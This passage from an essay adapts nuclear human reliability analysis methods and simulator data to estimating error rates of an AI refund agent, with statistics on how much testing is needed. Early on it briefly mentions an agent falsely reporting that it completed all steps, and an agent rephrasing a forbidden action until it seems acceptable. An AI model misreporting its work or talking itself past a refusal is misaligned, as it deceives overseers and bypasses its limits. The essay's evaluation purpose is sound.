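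The table has some problems as a list of performance shaping factors. Its entries overlap, as SPAR-H's do. Lack of knowledge, lack of awareness and complacency can all describe an agent using outdated information, and a long, rambling customer history could count as both fatigue and distraction. Some labels are also ambiguous. In the table, pressure means putting speed first, but elsewhere in the paper it corresponds to false reporting, as when an agent completes only the first and last of five steps and reports that it did all five. An engineer would have to define the condition precisely before measuring anything.

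### Which analogies hold up

Several of SPAR-H's factors have counterparts that testers can set directly. They can limit the agent's reasoning or its tool calls (available time), remove part of the refund policy (procedures), give the tools confusing field names (ergonomics) or ask for a refund with five conditions instead of one (complexity). Work processes could cover how agents hand work to each other. Experience is harder to vary. Testers can add worked examples to the agent's instructions, but only the developer can change the model's training, and comparing two models changes many other things too.

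Fatigue and fitness for duty don't transfer well to agents. A person tires over a shift and recovers by resting, but a refund agent that starts its thousandth run with an empty context is in the same condition as on its first. Long contexts may well cause errors, but the harness can clear the context instantly, so the shop should measure error rates against context length instead of applying a multiplier for hours worked. HEART's low morale has no obvious counterpart in agents, and neither does stress in the ordinary sense. Bellay and colleagues use "stress" to mean something closer to time pressure.

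Other conditions affect agents but have no real human equivalent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that results varied between identical runs, even with models set to give the least random output wherever the settings allowed it. They list arithmetic rounding and changing server load among the possible causes, so other customers' traffic could affect whether a refund goes through. A supplier can also replace the model behind every copy of an agent overnight. An agent also reads its own earlier output as input. Bellay and colleagues describe how an agent might correctly reject a forbidden action, then keep rephrasing it until one version seems acceptable.

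### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University varied the conditions agents worked under in controlled experiments and measured the effects. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The models worked on two benchmarks, each with one harness. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and an answer must match the correct one exactly. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds, and it succeeds if the final database is correct. Rabanser and colleagues kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

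They ran every task five times under normal conditions, then changed one condition at a time:

- **Tool faults.** Each call had a 20 percent chance of triggering a fault, usually a timeout, a server error, a rate limit or a network failure.
- **Changed environment.** The tools used different field names, date formats and response layouts with the same meaning.
- **Reworded prompts.** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

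For each condition, Rabanser and colleagues divided the agent's accuracy by its normal accuracy and capped the ratio at 1. Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* page lists the results for all 15 agents. The median ratio was 1.00 for both tool faults and the changed environment, but 0.82 for reworded prompts, where individual agents ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. With tool faults, one agent kept only 62 percent of its normal accuracy, while the other 14 kept at least 95 percent. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy from rewording. The researchers suggest that this is because an airline request has a narrow set of valid actions however the customer phrases it, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to a completely different search.

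In the fault test's published pseudocode, the harness retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent. All three retries fail only 10.5 percent of the time, so a fault reaches the agent in about 2 percent of calls. The test was therefore milder than it sounds, and the high ratios partly reflect the harness's retries.

Repeated runs showed how much an agent's results vary without any change in conditions. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, its consistency score for the task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average scores over both benchmarks ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and the researchers consider outcome consistency low. Agents chose similar kinds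 of action in each run but varied the order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

These scores also help show whether an agent's errors are concentrated on particular questions. The most accurate agent on GAIA got 79.2 percent of its answers right and had a consistency score of 0.84. If it had the same chance of success on every question, its expected consistency score over five runs would be about 0.47. It therefore failed mainly on particular questions, as GPT-5 did on the retail tasks that Cao and colleagues used. This supports HEART's approach of identifying the type of task before adjusting for conditions.

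Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which answers were wrong. On τ-bench, GPT-4o checked the runs for rule violations and most often found wrong charges and refunds. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and confidence but leaves out safety, improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose steadily.

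### From accuracy ratios to multipliers

Rabanser and colleagues don't turn their ratios into HRA multipliers, but the arithmetic is simple. If A is the normal accuracy and R the ratio under some condition, accuracy under that condition is A × R, and failures increase by a factor of

M = (1 − A × R) ÷ (1 − A)

For example, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives an accuracy of 60.3 percent and a ratio of 0.872 for reworded prompts. Rewording therefore lowers accuracy to 52.6 percent and raises the failure rate from 39.7 to 47.4 percent, a multiplier of 1.19. The table also includes two more agents, the most and least accurate on GAIA, and gives a multiplier for the odds of failure, as in SPAR-H's correction.

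| Agent and condition | Normal accuracy | Accuracy ratio | Failure multiplier | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on τ-bench, changed environment | 60.3% | 0.894 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 on τ-bench, reworded prompts | 60.3% | 0.872 | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| Most accurate on GAIA, reworded prompts | 79.2% | 0.88 | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| Least accurate on GAIA, reworded prompts | 12.9% | 0.66 | 1.05 | 1.59 |

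Rewording hurts the least accurate GAIA agent far more than the most accurate one when measured by the ratio. It hardly affects the weaker agent when measured by the failure multiplier, because that agent already fails 87 percent of the time and can't get much worse. The two agents' odds multipliers are almost the same. That is partly luck, since odds multipliers for rewording range from 1.0 to 1.9 across the 15 agents, but odds avoid the ceiling that distorts the failure multiplier. A ratio of 1 can also be misleading. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives ratios of 1 for both faults and rewording, but the agent succeeded only 20.5 percent of the time even without them.

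The same problem arises across types of task. Rabanser and colleagues found that the ratios for faults and changed environments had no clear relationship with GAIA's three levels of difficulty. This finding doesn't justify using one multiplier for every type of task, as HEART does, because a constant ratio of 0.95 would multiply failures by 1.45 on tasks with 90 percent accuracy but by only 1.02 on tasks with 30 percent. Most of the measured ratios were also so close to 1 that there was little variation to detect.

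These multipliers apply to whole runs, whereas a THERP-style tree needs one for each action. Suppose a GPT-5.2 run consists of ten independent and equally risky steps. Its normal accuracy then implies an error probability of 4.9 percent per step. If rewording affects all ten steps equally, each step's error probability rises to 6.2 percent, a multiplier of 1.26. But rewording may mainly affect the step where the agent interprets the request. If all the extra failures happen there, that step's error probability rises to 17.1 percent, a multiplier of about 3.5. The shop would need to count errors at each step to tell these cases apart.

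### Testing whether the effects multiply

Because Rabanser and colleagues changed one condition at a time, their results can't show what happens when two bad conditions coincide. Testing that requires a crossed experiment, in which the agent does the same tasks under normal conditions, under each bad condition alone and under both together. Two conditions make four combinations, and three make eight. Testers can then use the effects of the single conditions to predict the result for the combination, and compare that prediction with the actual result.

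Suppose the refund agent fails in 2 percent of runs normally, in 20 percent with a confusing search tool and in 20 percent with an incomplete policy (the figures are invented). Each condition alone multiplies the failure rate by 10, so applying both multipliers gives an impossible 200 percent. Multiplying the odds ratios instead gives a failure rate of 75 percent, and multiplying the accuracy ratios gives 35 percent. The agent should fail about 35 percent of the time if each condition adds its own separate chance of failure. A result near 75 percent would mean that the conditions make each other worse.

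Conditions with small effects would make a poor test of the three rules. For GPT-5.2 on τ-bench, the rules predict failure rates of about 55, 54 and 53 percent with both a changed environment and reworded prompts, and telling these apart would take a very large number of runs. Testers should choose conditions with large effects and tasks that the agent normally does well.

The conditions also need to be distinct. In the Princeton study, the changed environment on GAIA altered the tool output and also the wording of the questions, for example by adding "please" and "thank you" and removing capitals. Crossing that condition with reworded prompts would partly test rewording twice, much as SPAR-H analysts can count one difficulty under two factors.

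*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) crossed two conditions, rewording and tool faults, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, ran every task twice in each of two agent designs, giving 80 runs per model for each combination of conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.88 percent at baseline to 84.0 percent under the stronger rewording and faults together, so failures rose about fivefold. But the published figures don't allow a proper test of whether the effects multiply, because the baseline seems to combine runs with and without faults. No whole number of successes out of 80 gives 96.88 percent, but 155 out of 160 does.

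Gupta tested fault types one at a time, and the results suggest that "tool faults" may be too broad for one factor. Agents succeeded in 98.75 percent of 80 runs with timeouts alone and 93.75 percent of 80 runs with rate limits alone. The difference is only four runs, but Gupta also saw agents abandon tasks after hitting a rate limit instead of retrying. If that pattern holds, a shop whose payment service often limits requests would need a different multiplier from one whose service is merely slow.

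## How human error estimates fared when tested

Many of the numbers in THERP, HEART and SPAR-H rest on expert judgement, so it matters how well they predict real errors. Researchers have run only a few large tests. The first, in the 1980s, checked whether different analysts reached the same estimates. Later tests compared estimates with the errors people actually made. These comparisons are harder to arrange but more informative, because analysts using the same table can agree on a wrong number.

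### Fifteen teams at Ispra

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, organised the first test. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part. Most used THERP or SLIM. In SLIM, experts rate the working conditions and the analyst converts the ratings into a probability.

The teams began with routine test and maintenance procedures on the feedwater system of a German nuclear plant. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes how the organisers had to narrow this task twice. At first each team used its own methods, and the teams divided the work too differently for anyone to usefully compare their results. The organisers then asked every team to use THERP and SLIM on two specific errors, failing to notice a faulty check valve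 and leaving vent valves open after a test. The estimates still varied widely. Finally, the organisers picked a single error and supplied the whole analysis except the probability. The estimates varied less, but considerable differences remained because the teams used different THERP tables, or different rows of the same table.

Even when teams modelled the task the same way, many estimates differed by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Teams using THERP agreed with each other more closely than teams using any other method. THERP and SLIM also gave similar results, but partly because some teams had calibrated SLIM with THERP values.

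The teams that split the task into the smallest steps tended to overlook the most important errors, perhaps because the significant actions no longer stood out. Engineers who assign a probability to each of an agent's tool calls could run into the same problem.

The teams also analysed a diagnosis task, in which a plant loses outside power and the crew has 40 minutes to choose a response before the water in the steam generators falls to a critical level. The teams again broke the task down in different ways and reached very different error probabilities. The organisers had no observed errors for either task, so they couldn't tell which team came closest. They also compared single values without uncertainty bounds, so some of the disagreement may have been within the teams' margins of error.

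### Kirwan's comparison with known error rates

In the 1990s Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 British assessors to estimate error rates for 30 tasks from written descriptions. The true rates were known, but the assessors couldn't see them. Ten assessors used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method that Kirwan had developed for a nuclear reprocessing plant. The estimates of 23 assessors correlated significantly with the true rates, and 72 percent of all estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. The results were published in *Applied Ergonomics* in 1997.

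This is better than guessing, but a factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin. If the true error rate is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 falls within it. For a shop that pays 100,000 refunds, those limits correspond to 100 and 10,000 wrong payments. More than a quarter of the estimates fell outside even this margin. The assessors also had an easier job than the teams at Ispra because Kirwan and colleagues had already chosen and described the tasks. The study therefore supports using the three methods to sort well-defined tasks into rough bands, but it provides little evidence about whether analysts can find the right tasks to assess.

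### Fourteen crews at Halden

A third test used the kind of emergency for which nuclear analysts most often need HRA. The NRC's report *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes experiments at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, where 14 crews of licensed operators each faced easy and hard versions of two emergencies, a burst tube in a steam generator and a total loss of feedwater. Because of simulator problems, the researchers could use only ten crews' results for the loss of feedwater.

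Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions without seeing the crews' results, and the staff who analysed the crews' performance didn't see the predictions. The organisers had defined each possible failure in advance, usually as not completing some function in time, so the teams couldn't choose different events as teams had at Ispra.

The same action could be easy or very hard depending on the situation:

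| Action | Crews failing, easy version | Crews failing, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the steam generator with the burst tube | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 (no radiation readings) |
| Lower the pressure in the reactor cooling system | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 (a pump fault weakened the pressure spray) |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 (two false water levels) |

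After the researchers set aside the highest and lowest estimate for each action, the remaining predictions still varied about tenfold for the loss of feedwater and up to a hundredfold for the burst tube. No method was consistently high or low. This is a problem for regulators, who sometimes assume that a simple method gives a cautious upper limit. ASEP, Swain's shortened version of THERP, was supposed to give such a limit, but the team using it estimated an error probability of 0.025 for dealing with a leaking relief valve, and every crew that faced the leak failed to deal with it in time.

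The ASEP team assumed that crews would understand the situation once they were in the right procedure, so it counted only mistakes in carrying out the steps. Other teams also paid too little attention to diagnosis, and many underestimated the chance of error in the hardest actions.

In the hard version of the loss of feedwater, a crew could follow each step of the plant's procedures correctly and still fail, a possibility the estimates could miss. The procedures called for emergency cooling when the water level in two of the three steam generators dropped below 12 percent, but two of the level gauges had failed and would never show such a low value. To discover this, a crew had to notice that two of the readings had stopped falling without explanation. Meanwhile, the procedures kept the crew busy trying to restore the water supply by another route, which the scenario made impossible.

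Even the three successes are less reassuring than they look. Two crews started the cooling because of high pressure, a separate criterion they had met by accident. One had switched on the safety injection pumps early, and the other had struggled to lower the steam pressure. Only the third crew had spotted the false readings, and it had extra time because it was slow to depressurise. A count of successes does not show that the other two crews misunderstood the situation, just as it does not show that the agent approved a correct refund for a wrong reason.

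### Too few failures to check small probabilities

When ten crews all succeed, the true error probability is still very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 0.0002 to 0.17 according to the NRC. If one team predicted an error probability of 0.001 and another predicted 0.05, ten successes in a row would have a 99 percent chance under the first prediction and a 60 percent chance under the second, so the result hardly helps to choose between them. The researchers would have needed 693 crews for an even chance of seeing at least one failure at a rate of 0.001.

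The Halden experiments could show that an estimate was much too low for a very hard action, but they couldn't test the values near 0.001 that make up much of THERP and SPAR-H. The NRC therefore gave more weight to whether teams had ranked the actions correctly and identified what made them difficult.

The results allowed a rough check on THERP's dependence levels. All seven crews that started the emergency cooling too late still started it before the reactor core was damaged. Under high dependence, each of these crews would have had at least a 50 percent chance of failing to do so, and the chance of all seven succeeding would have been less than 1 percent. Under moderate dependence, the chance of all seven succeeding would have been up to 34 percent, which is consistent with the data.

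The crews recovered because they had 25 more minutes and because, once the steam generators were dry, flat lines at different levels made the broken gauges much easier to spot. The NRC concluded that analysts should consider what new information crews get after an error, instead of looking mainly at whether the same crew is following the same procedure.

### Several teams using the same method

At Halden only SPAR-H had two teams, so the researchers couldn't cleanly separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a smaller follow-up that could separate them. Four crews from an American nuclear plant worked through three emergencies on its training simulator, and nine teams of analysts predicted how they would do. Two teams used SPAR-H, two used ASEP, two used ATHEANA, two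 used a set of methods from the electricity industry, and the ninth used a hybrid. This time the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers.

All four crews failed the hardest action, and three of the four failed the next hardest. No crew failed either of the other two actions, although only three crews attempted the easiest one. Most methods ranked the actions correctly, apart from some confusion over the two hardest. For most actions, estimates from teams using the same method were within about a factor of ten of each other, though SPAR-H was less consistent than the other three methods. That was better than Liao and colleagues might have expected from the Halden study. The plant visits may have helped, and so may the experience of the analysts who had taken part in both studies.

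Many teams still underestimated the error probability for the action that every crew failed. More surprisingly, their estimates varied considerably for the easiest action, a burst tube with no complications, and a couple were much lower than the others. Liao and colleagues suggest that analysts disagree about the basic error probability under good conditions. If so, the problem lies in the number being multiplied as well as in the multipliers.

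Teams that used the same method reached different estimates partly because they grouped steps differently, disagreed about whether to credit the crew with catching its own mistakes, and rated the same performance shaping factor differently. The ratings differed in part because the factors' definitions overlap. Time was a particular problem because, in methods that calculate the error probability from the time available, a small difference in the estimated time can change the result a lot. Some analysts also noticed a difficulty that their method had no factor for, and each adjusted the method differently to include it.

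### Is there a stable rate to estimate?

Some critics thought better tables and clearer instructions would not be enough. In 1990 Ed Dougherty argued in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* that HRA needed a second generation of methods. He objected that existing methods treated operators too much like components with their own failure rates and gave too little weight to the situations that lead people into error. Erik Hollnagel made a similar case in his 1998 book on the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM).

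The Halden results give this criticism some support. When crews had to isolate a steam generator, 1 in 14 failed in one situation and 7 in 14 failed in another, so the task had no single error rate. THERP's performance shaping factors are meant to account for such differences, but Greco, Podofillini and Dang point out that error probabilities also vary within a single category of task and conditions, for example between scenarios and between plants. An average over the category may still be useful, provided the mix of situations stays the same.

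CREAM starts with the context. In the basic version, the analyst rates nine conditions, such as the available time, the quality of the procedures and the number of goals the person has to pursue at once. The balance of good and bad conditions determines how much control the person probably has over the situation, and each level of control has a range of error probabilities:

| Level of control | Error probability |
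|---|---|
| Strategic (planning well ahead) | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical (following known procedures) | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic (reacting to whatever stands out) | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled (close to random) | 0.1 to 1 |

These ranges are very wide and overlap, so they suit screening better than precise calculation. CREAM's extended version gives a narrower answer, but it returns to nominal probabilities for different types of failure and adjusts them for conditions, so Hollnagel didn't eliminate base rates entirely.

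In ATHEANA, which the NRC developed in the 1990s, analysts search for "error-forcing contexts", combinations of plant conditions and other influences that make an error much more likely. They might ask how the plant could behave differently from the textbook case, or when a normally sensible rule would give the wrong answer. To get the probability of an unrecovered error, they multiply the probability of the context by the probability of the unsafe action in that context and the probability that nobody corrects it.

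The shop could use the same approach for its refund agent. Suppose, using invented figures, that for 1 refund request in 200 the order system shows a parcel as returned when the customer still has it. If the agent pays 60 percent of these requests and a later check misses half of the payments, the probability of an uncaught wrong payment from this cause is 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.0015. The shop would probably reduce this probability more by fixing the parcel records than by making the agent more careful.

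Reviewers of ATHEANA in 1998, including Hollnagel, considered it a significant improvement on earlier methods, but found it cumbersome and its probabilities too dependent on expert judgement. In the Halden study, teams that looked for specific ways to fail, as ATHEANA's did, often explained better what could go wrong, but their probabilities weren't reliably better. The CREAM team missed many of the important conditions. No method, old or new, consistently outperformed the others.

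In 1990, Swain defended HRA in the same journal as Dougherty. He accepted that it lacked data and proof of accuracy, but still thought it useful in risk assessment. Boring later added that Swain's handbook already discusses thinking, context and wrong actions, the subjects that second-generation methods are supposed to have introduced. He also noted that analysts still use THERP widely but have neglected some of its successors.

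Another defence is that HRA can be useful even when its probabilities are poor. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, are wary of using HRA to estimate a system's overall chance of failure, for example when deciding whether to license it, because people put too much trust in the numbers. They suggest that HRA is arguably most useful for roughly ranking possible errors to improve the design.

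The simulator studies partly support human error estimates. Taken together, the Halden predictions ranked the four hardest actions in the burst-tube scenarios correctly, but didn't clearly separate the easier ones. Individual teams often got the order wrong. In the loss of feedwater, they tended to rate the second chance to start emergency cooling as harder than the first, largely because of how they treated dependence, but the crews found it easier. Some teams also gave very easy and very hard actions error probabilities that differed by less than a factor of ten. A shop could use such a ranking to decide which step to check first, but not how much a check is worth.

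### What changes when the operator is an AI agent

The shortage of failures is the easiest problem to solve with AI agents, because testers can clear an agent's memory and run the same refund again. Human crews learn from experience, which is why the Halden researchers varied the order of the scenarios. If an agent opens the wrong order once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 runs should produce about ten errors. That would give a 95 percent range of roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018 for the error probability, far narrower than any range from the simulator studies.

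However, rerunning one request 10,000 times gives the error rate for that request only. Suppose the shop receives 100 equally common kinds of request, and the agent always fails on one kind and never on the others, so its overall error rate is 1 percent. Testers who choose ten kinds at random have a 90 percent chance of leaving out the one that fails. They will then see no errors, however many times they run each request. Dougherty and Hollnagel's objection applies here too, and the remedy is to test more situations.

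Testers can also avoid much of the disagreement over ratings by changing a condition and measuring its effect, as the Princeton researchers did with tool faults. But this works only for conditions they think to test. Several methods at Halden failed to capture the effect of having to do a second job at the same time, and more accurate ratings of the other factors would not have fixed that.

Teams would disagree about how to divide an agent's task, as they did at Ispra, because the agent's log doesn't show how many tool calls make up one action. The shop could have two teams separately divide and label the same sample of runs, then resolve their differences before anyone calculates an error rate. It would also need to define normal conditions, since even experienced HRA teams seem to disagree about the baseline.

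Misread situations are likely to be the hardest problem. If every test order has an accurate record, no number of runs will show what the agent does when a parcel's recorded status is wrong. At Halden, two of the three successful crews escaped the false readings only because they had departed from the expected course, and a fleet of identical agents may lack some of that variety. Testers therefore have to plant false records, including ones that look normal.

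## Operator error databases and the data an agent estimate needs

With only 14 crews, the Halden researchers couldn't check small error probabilities. Researchers in the United States and South Korea have collected tens of thousands of observations from the simulator training that nuclear operators do throughout their careers. Their databases show what a shop would have to record about its refund agent. They also show that even a large collection can leave an analyst with few observations for one particular set of conditions.

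### Counting successes as well as errors

The NRC's earlier database, HERA, was built from reports of real incidents. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) describes how specialists reconstructed each incident in detail, at a rate of about one a month. By 2011 HERA held about 20 incidents, all with significant human performance problems. Analysts could learn why people had made mistakes, but they couldn't calculate an error rate because nobody had counted how often other crews did the same things correctly.

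The NRC replaced HERA with SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), which collects data from simulator training. According to *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance*, the company that runs the South Texas Project nuclear plant agreed to help develop it. Instructors divide each training scenario into expected responses, such as noticing that a pump has stopped. Before crews attempt the scenario, instructors record the context of each response, including the type of thinking it needs, the workload and the time available. After each session, the plant's staff record whether the crew's response was satisfactory. One data point is one response by one crew, so every success adds to the denominator of the error rate. Chang and Franklin report that analysts had about 7,000 data points in 2015 and 25,000 in 2018.

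Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, describes 14 crews that each lost a cooling pump, one of which failed to notice. The instructors had expected the failure to be easy to spot, and the alarm panel had been dark beforehand. But no procedure called for a check, so noticing depended on the operators' own awareness. Chang suggests that errors may be much more likely in such cases than when a procedure calls for the check. An incident report might have led to the same idea, but it couldn't have shown that the other 13 crews noticed the failure.

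The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's HuREX (Human Reliability data EXtraction) divides the work much more finely. Researchers review videos and logs of training sessions and judge every small action the procedures call for. An instruction to check a valve contains two such actions, because the supervisor must request the check and an operator must read and report the valve's position. In *Considerations for generating meaningful HRA data* (Kim, 2020), an action counts as an error only if it departs from the procedure and has a bad consequence, such as operating the wrong equipment. Many of the "no-cost" errors in Swain and Guttmann's handbook would therefore count as successes.

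The first HuREX project produced 10,768 data points from 223 sessions, or about 48 per session. The second produced about four times as many data points (44,585) from fewer sessions (168), or about 265 per session.

At first the HuREX researchers recorded detailed context only when an operator made an error. Kim explains that this can exaggerate the effect of a condition, because the condition may be just as common when operators succeed. The researchers later had to add the context of the successes. The shop would have the same problem if it kept full logs only of failed runs. If 80 percent of its wrong refunds involved a long customer history, long histories would appear to cause errors, even if 80 percent of its correct refunds involved them too.

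### Borrowing error rates from other industries

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, takes its numbers from existing studies as well as simulators. It sorts error rates by the five failure types used in IDHEAS-ECA, from detection to coordination between teams, and by 20 conditions that affect performance. Of the draft's 27 tables, three contain base error rates, 17 show how much other conditions change the rate, and the rest cover subjects such as dependence and recovery.

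The evidence behind the entries varies a great deal. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a few rows. One gives an error rate of 0.5 for dispensing medicine without suitable plans or procedures, and another gives 0.2 for railway operators who fail to check hardware at the start of a shift. A third, based on expert judgement, puts the probability of dismissing critical data at 0.0016 normally and 0.25 for operators who have already formed a wrong expectation. The draft warns analysts not to use its tables without checking the data first. The NRC released the final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) in July.

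HEART and SPAR-H multiply the effects of different conditions, whereas IDHEAS adds the increases unless data support another rule. If one condition triples the error rate and another quadruples it, multiplying gives a factor of 12. Adding the increases of 2 and 3 to the baseline of 1 gives a factor of 6.

### Four estimates for one emergency

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, used both simulator databases to estimate how often crews would fail to start emergency cooling after losing all feedwater, a task the Halden crews also had to perform. Three analyses of SACADA data gave 0.019, 0.039 and 0.061. HuREX data gave 0.039, but for a different plant design.

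These totals agree within a factor of about three, but the estimates for the individual steps differ more. Two of the SACADA analyses divided the job into the same three steps, but one used only data points whose context matched exactly, while the other also included similar contexts.

| Step | Exact matches only | Similar contexts added |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 0.0033 | 0.013 (2 errors in 155) |
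| Decide what to do | 0.053 | 0.0034 (4 in 1,169) |
| Carry it out | 0.0050 | 0.0024 (1 in 420) |
| Whole job | 0.061 | 0.019 |

The estimates for the decision differ about fifteenfold, and those for noticing the warning differ fourfold in the opposite direction. A shop that used such numbers to choose which step to check would pick a different step depending on which analysis it used.

Exact matches are scarce because SACADA's conditions can combine in 60,000 to 3 million ways for each type of thinking, while the database in this comparison had about 18,000 data points. The analyst who added similar contexts sensibly never merged the worst level of a condition with a milder one. Even so, two of the three estimates are based on one or two errors.

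Recovery data are also sparse. The analysts halved the HuREX estimate of 0.078 because the procedure includes a later step for the crew to check the result. They had no data on how often that check catches errors, so they assumed it catches half of them. Kim adds that the training sessions lasted only 30 to 40 minutes, too short to show slow recoveries. The data also rarely cover fires, large earthquakes or work outside the control room.

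All of this concerns fairly ordinary versions of the emergency. The two analyses in the table assumed that the crew's decision was clear, and neither covers a case like the false water levels at Halden.

### Combining new counts with an earlier estimate

Analysts who have only a few observations can combine them with an earlier estimate, called a prior, by Bayesian updating. Kim and colleagues give the formula from one of the SACADA analyses:

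new estimate = (prior estimate × prior weight + errors) ÷ (prior weight + opportunities)

The prior weight is the number of opportunities the earlier estimate counts as. Suppose the shop's agent has an estimated error probability of 0.05 for checking the refund policy, and the shop tests it on 40 refunds for a new type of product and sees no errors. If the earlier estimate counts as 20 opportunities, the new estimate is (0.05 × 20 + 0) ÷ 60, or 0.017. If it counts as 200, the new estimate is 0.042.

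When there are no errors in the data, a very small weight can produce an estimate far lower than the number of trials can support. The SACADA analysis that used exact matches set the weight at 0.001, which would give the shop an estimate of about one in a million from 40 trials without an error. The HuREX researchers used a Jeffreys prior, which is equivalent to having already seen half an error in one opportunity. It gives 0.5 ÷ 41, or about 0.012.

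A full Bayesian analysis produces a range of plausible error probabilities as well as a single estimate. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, tried this on a simplified version of IDHEAS-ECA with 21 made-up data entries. As in the real database, the harsher conditions had fewer entries. In three test cases, the 95th percentile of the error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th percentile. They say the ratio can reach 5 to 10 for conditions with fewer than three entries. When a condition had no entries, the range was unchanged from the prior. The prior allowed a condition to raise the error rate at most fivefold, so the real uncertainty could be wider.

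### How many clean trials an agent needs

A shop with a new agent may have no prior worth using. It can still work out how much testing it needs. If an action has error probability p, the chance of n correct trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the error probability after n trials without an error:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To show that an error probability is below 1 in 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 clean trials (exactly 2,995). With one error it needs about 4,740 trials, and with two about 6,300. Someone also has to label the trials accurately, because a reviewer who misses an error will count that trial as clean.

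An agent that barely meets the standard will probably fail this test. With a true error probability of 1 in 2,000, it has a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. The shop therefore needs an agent far better than the standard, or a much longer test. For a standard of one in a million, it would need three million error-free trials, and testers of conventional software face the same limit.

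### Thirty steps are not thirty trials

The calculation assumes independent trials, but the steps in a run share the same customer and context, and often the same misunderstanding. Suppose an agent makes 30 tool calls per run, and the shop wants one error rate for all of them. The shop tests 100 runs and finds no errors in 3,000 calls.

Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the design effect. If each run has m steps and the correlation between errors at any two steps of a run is r, the number of observations has to be divided by

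1 + (m − 1)r

For m = 30 and r = 0.3, this is 9.7. The 3,000 calls are equivalent to about 309 independent trials, so the upper bound is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. To reach 1 in 1,000, the shop would need about 29,100 error-free calls, or 970 runs.

Longer runs add little information. At r = 0.3, a run of 30 steps is equivalent to 3.1 independent trials and a run of 300 steps is equivalent to 3.3. No run can be equivalent to more than 1 ÷ r trials. A HuREX session with 265 data points may likewise contain much less information than 265 independent data points would.

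The correction is approximate, and the shop can't estimate r from a test without errors. It would have to use other runs in which the agent made mistakes. If it has none, it can assume the worst case, r = 1, and count each run as a single trial. The upper bound after 100 clean runs is then 3 percent.

### Filling a table of steps and conditions

An agent version of HEART or SPAR-H needs error rates for different steps under different conditions. The refund job has five steps. If the shop considers five conditions, such as a confusing search tool or an incomplete policy, and each is either good or bad, there are 2^5 = 32 combinations. A table with an error rate for each step under each combination has 160 cells. Each run tests every step once under one combination, so 3,000 clean trials per cell would take 96,000 runs. With three levels for each condition, the table would have 1,215 cells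 and the test would take 729,000 runs.

The shop could assume that each condition has the same effect whatever the others are, and estimate five effects instead of 32 combinations. The crossed experiments described earlier would first have to support that assumption. Alternatively, the shop could merge similar combinations, as the SACADA analyst did, but it would have to decide which ones are similar enough.

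Hierarchical models are a middle option. They give each cell its own error rate but assume that the rates of related cells are scattered around a common average. Each cell's estimate uses the Bayesian updating formula, but the related cells help to determine the prior and its weight. Suppose the average error rate across the refund cells is 2 percent and the weight is 100. A cell with no errors in 10 trials then gets an estimate of (0.02 × 100 + 0) ÷ 110, or 1.8 percent, which is more believable than the observed rate of zero.

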